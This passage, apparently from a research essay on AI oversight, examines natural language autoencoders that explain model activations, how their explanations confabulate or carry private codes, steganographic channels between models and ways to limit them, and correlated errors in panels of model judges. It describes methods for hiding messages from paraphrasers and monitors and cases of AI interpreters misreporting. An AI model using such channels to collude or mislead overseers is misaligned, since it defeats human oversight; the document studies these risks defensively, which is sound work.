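Chalnev, who independently invented much the same method, reported this limit in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026). For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, Chalnev's verbaliser described Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions, the nearest match among 1,000 candidates was the correct activation 95.7% of the time. Chalnev also points out that a verbaliser that can guess the original text can reason from it and report a conclusion the activation never contained.

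The verbaliser can also get no reward for a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero and the expected loss is 2 with or without the description.

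### Testing for hidden content

If a verbaliser hides information in its exact wording, rewriting the text should destroy that information and lower the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drops didn't grow as training went on.

Two harsher rewrites reduced reconstruction accuracy much more. One cut the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites removed content as well as changing the wording. That seems right, although it is a little uncomfortable that contradictory claims helped the reconstructor, since they can't all be true.

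The same team saw something close to the failure it was testing for in early experiments without the warm start, when some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The team added the warm start in response and hasn't observed steganography since, but thinks enough optimisation would probably produce it. Even with the warm start, the writing got steadily worse during training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) looked for a private dialect in a smaller NLA that Anthropic also released, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï had expected to find one. Another model rewrote 60 explanations without changing their meaning, and Denamganaï measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the explanation of a different conversation. The median was 2.1%. Shuffling the words of an explanation moved the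 reconstruction by 15.2%, so whatever convention the two halves share depends more on word order than on word choice.

This is fairly reassuring, but about one rewrite in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and a reader could not tell which ones from the text. The rewriting model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share habits with the verbaliser and have left them in the text, where an unrelated model would have changed them.

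The rewriting test also has a more basic weakness, since it catches only codes that depend on form. In the swapped-words example, a careful paraphraser might change "honest" to "truthful", which would preserve the false meaning. If the reconstructor's convention applies to the meaning, the FVE would barely change.

Replacing the reconstructor can catch such codes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto built small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the correct content of every activation could be computed. In all five runs of the standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Changing the wording in the parts of the text that carried a code harmed the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the verbaliser's own reconstructor, but in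 only 8% to 23% with a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbaliser's output. True claims kept their effect with either reconstructor, so the replacement wasn't simply worse at reconstruction.

One of these codes appeared in place of a detail that the audited model had not yet read. The activation couldn't have contained that detail, so the sentence served only as a channel between the two halves. Nobody had rewarded secrecy, and the verbalisers had started from correct descriptions.

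The models in those runs were tiny and their language consisted of a few fixed templates, so it is unclear how often the same thing would happen at scale. Dingeto found a different problem in the released Qwen NLA. Changing a specific claim to a false one measurably changed the reconstruction in only about 2% of 1,517 cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses some real dependence (in a control where the activation did contain a topic, it recovered that topic only 28% of the time). Still, a claim that doesn't affect the score can't be carrying a code, and most of the specific claims in that NLA seem to affect it very little.

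### Carthage and the false start

In July 2026, two researchers retrained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the finished explanations depend on Claude's starting summaries. They used Anthropic's code with a fifth of the documents. Their ordinary version reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

The researchers first added one sentence to the end of every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. The sentence had disappeared completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses some of them without helping the reconstructor.

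The researchers then made the bias harder to separate from the content by asking Claude to weave a love of Carthage into each summary. One summary compared the rhythm of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, two explanations in 1,000 still mentioned it, without affection.

In the last experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It still correctly quoted the last word of the passage, "wheat", as it almost always did. After training, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each claim against the text. They called a claim "plausible"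 if it was true of the text, because they had no way to check whether it was true of Qwen's internal processing.

| Starting summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started on falsehoods ended up scoring almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary NLA became less accurate as its score improved.

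The Carthage results show that training removes a remark that is the same everywhere, because it doesn't help to tell activations apart. But a falsehood that varies with the text can help, and training doesn't reliably remove it. If the starting summaries described every deceptive plan as cautious, the word "cautious" would help the reconstructor to recognise such plans, and training would create no pressure to replace it. The experiments didn't include a direct test of this, but the false start suggests that the euphemism could survive. It would resemble Sol's description of the malicious pull request, except that the habit would come from the starting data and the shared score would maintain it.

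An NLA may score so well on false statements because a few true details account for nearly all of the score. Claude kept quoting the last word correctly even when told to invent everything else, and an activation taken at the end of a passage probably depends heavily on that word. A test in *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) supports this idea. Removing the first two paragraphs of an explanation hardly affected the reconstruction, while removing the final paragraph, which deals with the last token, damaged it badly. The two researchers also trained an NLA whose starting summaries contained only the final paragraph, and it reached 0.67 in a shorter run.

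The other possibility is that the false statements themselves carry information. Claude may make one kind of false statement when the text is a recipe and another when it is a court report, and the reconstructor could learn to use these differences to recover the text. Subliminal learning is a precedent, in which a model trained on another model's number preferences also acquires its preference for a particular animal.

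If the final paragraph of each explanation carries the information, the false claims are padding and a developer could cut them. If the false claims carry information, the two halves share a private code that began by accident in Claude's inventions. Final paragraphs alone score 0.67, which leaves little for the rest to add and suggests that the false claims are mostly padding. But a verbaliser limited to one paragraph may learn to pack more into it, so the score doesn't rule out a code. A more direct test would replace the false claims in each explanation with false claims from another passage, leave the final paragraph unchanged, and check whether the FVE falls.

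Qwen2.5-7B is a small, dated model, and the training set was also small. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was only 0.61. Comparing scores between different audited models is risky, but ranking these NLAs by FVE would have put the least accurate ones first.

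### How often the explanations are wrong

Lek and colleagues measured errors in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each explanation into single claims and had a judge model check each one against the source text. The judge found that 92.6% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma 3 12B, and about 76% for the larger Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Size seems to help, but a reader who took any of these explanations literally would be wrong most of the time.

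The explanations were still informative. A model given only the explanation could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. In Anthropic's example of a typical error, an NLA given a text about a historical dynasty may name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The claim is false, but it still identifies the dynasty for both the reader and the reconstructor.

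More training doesn't seem to fix this. The rate of false claims in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. The correlation between the FVE and a combined index of the two problems was between 0.78 and 0.96.

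A richer score reduces unsupported claims somewhat. In Flow-NLA, proposed by Lek and colleagues, the reconstructor receives a blurred copy of the activation along with the text and must remove the blur. A word such as "horizontal" now raises the score because it helps the reconstructor choose between directions that the blurred copy leaves open. Unsupported claims fell from 83.7% to 71.9% on Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% on Gemma 3 12B, with little change in how informative the explanations were. Most claims were still unsupported, though, and the two halves still trained towards a joint score.

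### What a reconstruction score certifies

A high FVE means that one particular reconstructor can roughly recover the activation from the text. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't make the text a true description of the activation. They imagine an explanation that lists the words that triggered the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then states its purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, someone could delete the stated purpose, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit altered the reconstruction. An overseer mostly wants to know the purpose, because it concerns what the model is doing.

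Denamganaï measured the gap on the released Qwen NLA by testing whether each original explanation gave a better reconstruction than alternative explanations. The original did better in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. It did better in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false, where chance would give 50%. The 95% interval for that figure, based on 35 conversations, is about 47% to 73%, so the NLA may have been unable to distinguish the originals from the altered copies.

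In one of these pairs, the original mentioned trademark compliance and the altered copy mentioned copyright instead. On average, false changes of this sort increased the reconstruction's error by only 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The test also favored the NLA, because it compared the reconstructor's guesses with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

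All these claims were about the text, so anyone can check them. Overseers care more about claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the user". Neither Denamganaï's test nor the error counts cover those, so the NLA might do better or worse on them.

NLAs have still led to real discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA explanations repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for, and found, training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language. In another case, explanations suggested that the model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The team edited the text to say "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation.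 The planned rhyme changed about half the time. The evidence in these cases came from the training data and the model's behaviour, not from the FVE.

NLAs have helped auditing agents in staged tests, but Anthropic advises users to read NLA explanations for their themes and to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This advice is sensible, but Šekrst and Geld object that it works best where it is least needed. Investigators can confirm a claim about rhymes or languages in several ways, but there may be no independent record of a deployed model's hidden goal. The overseer would then have only the NLA's explanation and its score.

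An overseer shouldn't use that score as a lie detector. Dingeto simulated an editor who inserts false words into an explanation and picks the ones that keep the score highest. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a lie would otherwise cause. A developer can reasonably train the two halves on a joint score, but the overseer needs evidence from another source, such as a reconstructor that never trained with the verbaliser, or claims whose truth the overseer already knows.

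Dingeto's remedy is to change the audited model. During training, small extra predictors keep chosen facts easy to read from the model's activations, so that a probe (a simple linear classifier) can later check what the verbaliser writes about them. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe separated the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. The AUROC was still 0.95 when the simulated editor chose the lies. The method protects only facts that the developer selected in advance. On words outside that selection, the probe did no better than one on an ordinary model.

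## How much can an explanation hide, and how can that be limited?

Dingeto's small NLAs developed private codes that nobody had asked for and that a person reading the text could not have spotted. Computer scientists have studied hidden messages since the 1970s, first in programs that leak data and later in letters that a guard reads. Their theory gives an upper limit on how much an explanation could hide and suggests ways to lower it, but it can't settle whether a particular explanation hides something.

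### The leaking program and the prisoners

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from secretly passing that data to the program's owner, as it might. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

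An operating system can block the obvious routes, such as files and messages. It can't block the bill, because the owner has to receive it, and the details of the charge could carry data. The program also affects how fast the computer runs, which other programs can observe. Lampson pointed out that even a tiny effect of this kind can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly. An interpreter's explanation resembles the bill because the overseer needs it and so can't block it.

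Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one job to the next and to call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The customer must determine everything the program puts into the bill and the less obvious channels, for example by working out the charge from a published price list. Where this is impractical, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its size. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

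*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them and will punish any sign of a secret. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one also alters them. During the Second World War, an American postal censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning but apparently destroyed a signal. In an oversight chain, the overseer is the warden, and the prisoners may be the audited model and its interpreter, or two interpreters.

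The prisoners' letters carry an authentication code, extra digits that show a letter is genuine. Simmons later summarised, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, how the prisoners can use some of these digits to hide a message, losing the same amount of protection against forgery. With a 20-bit code, a forger succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of the bits for a hidden message, the forger succeeds once in 4,096, and the visible letter stays the same. Detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. Explanations have a similar weakness, because the freedom an honest interpreter needs to describe what it found can also be used to hide a message.

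Christian Cachin, a cryptographer, made "looks ordinary" precise. Let P₀ give the probability of each possible message from an innocent sender, and P₁ the probability from a sender who is hiding something. In the version that Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, restate, the hiding is secure to within ε if the relative entropy between the two is at most ε:

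D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(x) ln [P₁(x) / P₀(x)] ≤ ε

The sum runs over all possible messages x, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose an honest interpreter opens half its reports with "Overall" and half with "In summary", while a dishonest one uses "Overall" 60% of the time. The relative entropy is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If a warden thinks the two kinds of interpreter are equally likely and sees one opening, it can identify the right kind at most 55% of the time. Counting how often each phrase appears in 100 independent openings raises that to about 84%. But if the dishonest interpreter also uses each phrase half the time, the relative entropy is zero and counting won't help, even though each opening can still carry one bit.

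With language models, a more basic difficulty is that nobody knows P₀. To estimate it, the overseer would have to collect innocent explanations from the model, but picking those out requires the test it lacks. Anwar and colleagues call this circular, and add that reasoning varies so much between models that a sample from one may not suit another. Limiting the room for a hidden message avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing what ordinary text looks like.

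### Counting the bits

If an interpreter can choose among N different reports, its choice carries at most log₂ N bits, counting both honest and hidden content.

| Report | Possible versions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Form with five fields, four options each | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 150 tokens, one free two-way choice every ten tokens | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 15 bits |
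| 150 tokens, one free two-way choice at every token | 2¹⁵⁰ | 150 bits |
| 150 tokens, each any of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁵⁰ | about 2,490 bits |

The last row is much too high, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish that a reader would reject. The true figure for readable prose depends on how many natural ways there are to continue a sentence, but even the lowest of the three estimates is higher than the figure for the form. The 150-token length is the limit from the Carthage experiments, and Sol's written analysis for METR was far longer.

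The count must include everything the recipient can observe. If the interpreter may leave a field blank, each field has five options and the form's ceiling rises to 11.6 bits. If the recipient can see which of eight minutes the form arrived in, the timing adds three more bits. An overseer can close these gaps by rejecting incomplete forms and releasing all reports at a fixed time. Bits also add up across reports, so yes-or-no verdicts on 1,300 transcripts could carry 1,300 bits to a recipient who sees them all. Lampson's rule against memory helps because using a fresh copy of the interpreter for each transcript would make it harder to spread one message over many verdicts.

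A low limit on the number of bits in an interpreter's report restricts how much information models can exchange, but it doesn't make the report true. Ten bits are too few to describe a new plan but plenty for a signal that two models can already decode, and a false "safe" verdict takes only one bit. The limit also doesn't cover the audited model's transcript, which has ample room for signals to the interpreter unless someone rewrites or cuts it first.

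### What a paraphraser can remove

A paraphraser acts as an active warden. Call the secret S, the original explanation X and the paraphrase Y, and write I(S;X) for the number of bits that X reveals about S. If the paraphraser sees only X, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

A rewriter who doesn't know the secret S can't add information about it, but can remove some. An explanation consists of a meaning M and its wording. An ideal paraphraser works out M and then chooses fresh wording at random, so the paraphrase Y depends only on M. This means I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;M), and whatever the wording alone revealed is gone. Because the paraphrase is faithful, a reader can also recover M from Y, so I(S;Y) ≥ I(S;M). The two are therefore equal, and the paraphrase reveals exactly as much about the secret as the meaning did.

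An interpreter can hide information in its choice of which facts to report, even when every fact is true. If it has found ten facts and its summary has space for three, it can choose among 120 selections, which is enough to encode 6.9 bits. If it can also vary the order, there are 720 versions, or 9.5 bits. A paraphraser can remove the extra 2.6 bits by always putting events in date order, but it can't undo the selection because it never saw the other seven facts.

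An explanation can mislead through its choice of what to include, even when it contains no hidden message. A faithful paraphrase of Sol's account of the pull request would have been just as misleading as the original.

Real paraphrasers fall well short of the ideal. Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write loan summaries that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject each applicant from the summary. In this artificial task, nationality determined the right decision, and a reader who missed the signal could be right only about 70% of the time. They planted six signals, two of each kind, and had the original Qwen model rewrite the summaries once lightly and once aggressively. The table gives the trained reader's accuracy for each pair of signals.

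| Where the signal was | Original text | Light rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording or grammar | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The light rewrite eliminated only one signal. The aggressive one disrupted all four signals that weren't carried by the meaning, but a model that compared the texts judged that it had damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. It also made applicants look better. On summaries with no hidden signal, the share of applicants that a separate reader rejected, among those it should have rejected, fell from 67% to 59% after the aggressive rewrite, because vaguer language had blurred the figures that counted against them. An overseer who rewrites reports to prevent collusion could lose bad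 news in the same way. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often, because signals that arise naturally in training may be fainter than these planted ones and easier to remove.

Removing only part of a hidden signal also helps less than it seems to. Suppose a paraphraser leaves a two-way choice of wording alone one time in five and otherwise picks at random. The recipient then reads each choice correctly 60% of the time. Each choice carries only about 0.03 bits, but a thousand of them can carry 29. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting cut a receiving model's recovery of secrets from 98.8% to 45%, but that pairs whose messages went through a rewriter from the start still learned to communicate. A receiver with no memory of earlier exchanges did little better than chance, so clearing a model's memory between jobs, much as Lampson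 proposed, may be a useful addition to rewriting.

### Measuring what only one reader can use

The data-processing inequality assumes a reader of unlimited skill, but rewriting can make information easier for a reader with ordinary limits to use. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do this with coded reasoning about coin flips. They rewarded it for helping a model that didn't know the code, and penalised it for changing the answers of the model that did. Both models could use the resulting text. For an overseer, rewriting the message this way may be better than destroying it, since it leaves evidence of what the models were communicating.

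The reward in that experiment came from a measure called the steganographic gap. Two models get the same text and a task with known answers. One, the receiver, may have a code for reading hidden information in the text. The other, the "sentinel", is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. The gap is how much the text improves the receiver's performance minus how much it improves the sentinel's. With one of the loan signals hidden in meaning, the receiver was right 100% of the time and the sentinel 72%. If both would do equally well without the summary, the gap is 28 points. All six signals produced gaps of 27 to 52 points, including the two that paraphrasing had left almost untouched.

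This definition is more practical than Cachin's because it doesn't need a sample of text known to be free of hidden messages. It also reflects how a hidden message affects decisions. Short messages are harder to detect statistically than long ones, but a single bit that changes an important decision can produce a large gap.

But the result depends heavily on the sentinel. In one loan test the sentinel scored only 48%, partly because the style of the summaries was unfamiliar. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its score rose to 65%, so about a third of the original gap was not due to secrecy. A sentinel related to the receiver can instead make the test understate secrecy. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly because the GPT-4.1 sentinels could partly read the cipher.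 Using sentinels from several model families would make sense.

A code that every model can decode produces no gap. In another version of the loan task, a trained model conveyed its decision through the tone of the summary, and an untrained model decoded the tone just as well. Oversight chains need to catch such codes when people would miss them, as they would have missed that "flowers" meant boats. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the sentinel, or models that approximate human comprehension, which seems the right choice here despite the cost. A receiver that detects signs of a test can also underperform to close the gap, and to set the task, the overseer has to guess what the hidden message is about.

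### Protocols that leave no room

Cryptographers have tried to prevent hidden messages instead of measuring them. One of their examples is poker played over a network, with encrypted messages in place of a dealer. Two players gain an unfair advantage if they secretly share their cards, and the encryption can help them because it needs random numbers, in which messages can be hidden. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) addresses the apparent contradiction that secure protocols need randomness, yet earlier proofs had shown that enough randomness makes hidden messages impossible to detect.

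The solution has two phases. Before the deal, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They could hide messages at this stage but would gain nothing by it, because nobody has any cards yet and cheats could have talked beforehand anyway. Once play begins, there is exactly one acceptable message for each move a player can choose. The others can't predict that message, but they can verify it using a cryptographic proof that has only one valid form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game. An accomplice who knew a player's secret key could extract information from the proofs, so the players exchange sealed paper envelopes before the deal to ensure that no accomplice knows it.

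Cheating players can then communicate no more than they could if a trusted dealer kept every player isolated. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand and signal through their bets. The guarantee holds for finite games in which everyone sees every move, but small changes to a game can break it. Ordinary poker qualifies, but no such protocol exists for a version in which players see only how many cards someone exchanges, not which ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover signals outside the game's moves, such as a cough or a well-timed pause.

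Paper envelopes are awkward on a network, so in 2008 Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, replaced them with a go-between that handles every message. The go-between adds randomness instead of reducing it. In many cryptographic schemes, many different strings can represent the same content, so the go-between replaces the sender's string with a random equivalent, which destroys anything hidden in the original choice. Alwen and colleagues compare this go-between to Simmons's warden. If it is corrupt, the players can collude again, but their private information stays private and the result stays correct. Players can also signal by choosing when to quit. A player who can stop at any of 16 rounds can send four bits this way, and the security model has to allow for that.

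These guarantees don't carry over to English explanations. Many different sentences could acceptably come next, so the other parties have no single correct one to check against. A cryptographic go-between has an exact rule for which strings are equivalent, but there is no such rule for English. The wartime censor thought "dead" and "deceased" were equivalent, and the recipient plainly didn't. A corrupt paraphraser can change the findings, whereas Alwen and colleagues' design prevents a corrupt go-between from falsifying the result. The paraphraser may also be a model related to the interpreter, with the same habits of wording.

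Another problem is that both designs permit prior agreement. Models with shared training resemble players who met before the game, and isolating them doesn't remove their shared focal points or blind spots. In interactive proofs with separated provers, the verifier addresses this by asking questions the provers couldn't prepare for. Neither design makes participants honest, since a poker player can still bluff.

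### Forms instead of prose

A restricted report format borrows the most useful part of the 2005 design. If the overseer writes the fields and every field requires an answer, there should be only one correct way to fill in the form for any set of facts. This removes wording as a channel for hidden messages, along with most of the interpreter's freedom to choose which facts to report, which paraphrasing doesn't limit. A form for the Hugging Face transcripts might have included a field for whether an agent's description of its code matched what the code did. For the malicious pull request, Sol would have had to report the mismatch or give an answer that a person could show to be false.

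A bare answer is hard to check, so the overseer will usually want a citation to the transcript. The choice of one entry out of 1,000 can hide about 10 bits, as much as the whole five-field form. Requiring the interpreter to cite the earliest entry that supports its answer can remove most of that capacity, because there is again only one correct choice. However, somebody has to verify that choice, and the earliest entry may not be the clearest.

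The bigger drawback of a form is the honest information it leaves out. A ten-bit form can distinguish at most 1,024 situations, and the overseer has to think of them in advance. A form designed before July 2026 would probably have had no field for hundreds of agents organising an attack on a message board. A box for other comments would solve that, but it would also bring back prose and its capacity for hidden messages. An overseer could let people read the comments and send only the form to other models, since a code meant for a model is of little use to a person. That protects against messages between models, but the comments could still mislead the person, and the protection fails as soon as someone pastes them into another model.

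A smaller addition is an "other" option in each field, which raises the most an explanation can hide from 10 bits to 11.6. When the interpreter chooses it, a person checks the transcript itself instead of reading more of the interpreter's prose. If an interpreter used it for one in twenty of the 1,300 transcripts, people would have 65 to check. They couldn't read all of those in full, so the interpreter would also have to cite the relevant entry, and each citation could hide about 10 more bits.

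## How many independent opinions does a panel of models give?

An interpreter can write a false "safe" even on a form that leaves no room for a hidden message. One safeguard is to have several interpreters fill in the same form and compare their answers. However, five matching answers are little better evidence than one if all five models tend to go wrong on the same cases.

### Counting the votes

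Suppose three readers each miss 20% of the problems in a set of transcripts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same problem 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each reader's misses have a common cause, such as a type of attack that none of them recognises. All three readers miss those problems, which make up 10% of the total. Each reader also misses one in nine of the remaining problems, and all three miss the same one about 0.1% of the time. Together they miss about 10% of all problems, roughly twelve times as many as independent readers with the same individual miss rate. Adding more readers with the same blind spot would not reduce that 10%.

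The effective number of votes summarises this loss. Score each of *n* judges 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Let *v* be the variance of one judge's score and *r* the average correlation between two judges' scores. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = (*v*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For *m* fully independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

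*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with *r* = 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two, independent votes. As the panel grows, the number of independent votes, *m*, approaches 1/*r*, so such a panel could never provide more than about 2.3.

The three readers above also have a correlation of 0.44. Two of them miss the same problem 11.1% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent, and dividing the difference by the variance (0.2 × 0.8) gives 0.44. Nine readers like them would therefore count as two votes. But all nine would miss the same problem 10% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent readers. The effective number therefore overstates how well a panel catches problems when any member can raise an alarm. It is better to measure how many known problems every member of such a panel misses.

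The effective number is also a poor test for deliberate collusion, because interpreters that disagreed on ordinary cases but colluded on one important case would look nearly independent in any average.

### Measured panels

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task gave each model two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and a model's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with most of them. On 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

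The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting didn't help much, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

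Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Kohli therefore repeated the test on RewardBench, where each judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but the models' errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, were less accurate, but their errors were much less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product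 labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Panel size makes little difference in this table. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) similarly found that 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on the same kinds of question that Kohli used.

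Two models giving the same wrong answer is worse for an overseer than two giving different wrong answers, because there is no disagreement to investigate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured how often this happens using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%. Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers.

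For the similar finding mentioned earlier, Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement beyond that level indicates similarity. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The trend towards more similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

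Some reported correlations exaggerate the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Some of the reported correlation must therefore come from the outcomes.

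### Agreement among models and agreement with people

A panel can also agree on a standard that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* measured this with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer. For ratings of whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.36 between two people, 0.36 between two models, and 0.21 between a model and a person. An overseer who saw only that the models agreed with each other as much as people did might have wrongly concluded that the models were applying people's standards.

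Adding models to the panel helped only up to a point. One model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two people's ratings, and the average of five models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.38. Extrapolating to an unlimited panel of similar models gives about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for a single additional person. Models did much better at judging whether an answer met the stated requirements of the task, which is easier to check. On that question, the average of two models already did slightly better than one person. This is another reason to ask interpreters whether the code matches its description rather than whether the agent behaved well.

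People seem to make less correlated errors than models do, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kohli estimated that ten people's answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But the test treated the majority's answer as correct, so any error that most people shared would have been scored as a correct answer.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem with software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar signals warranted launching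 an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

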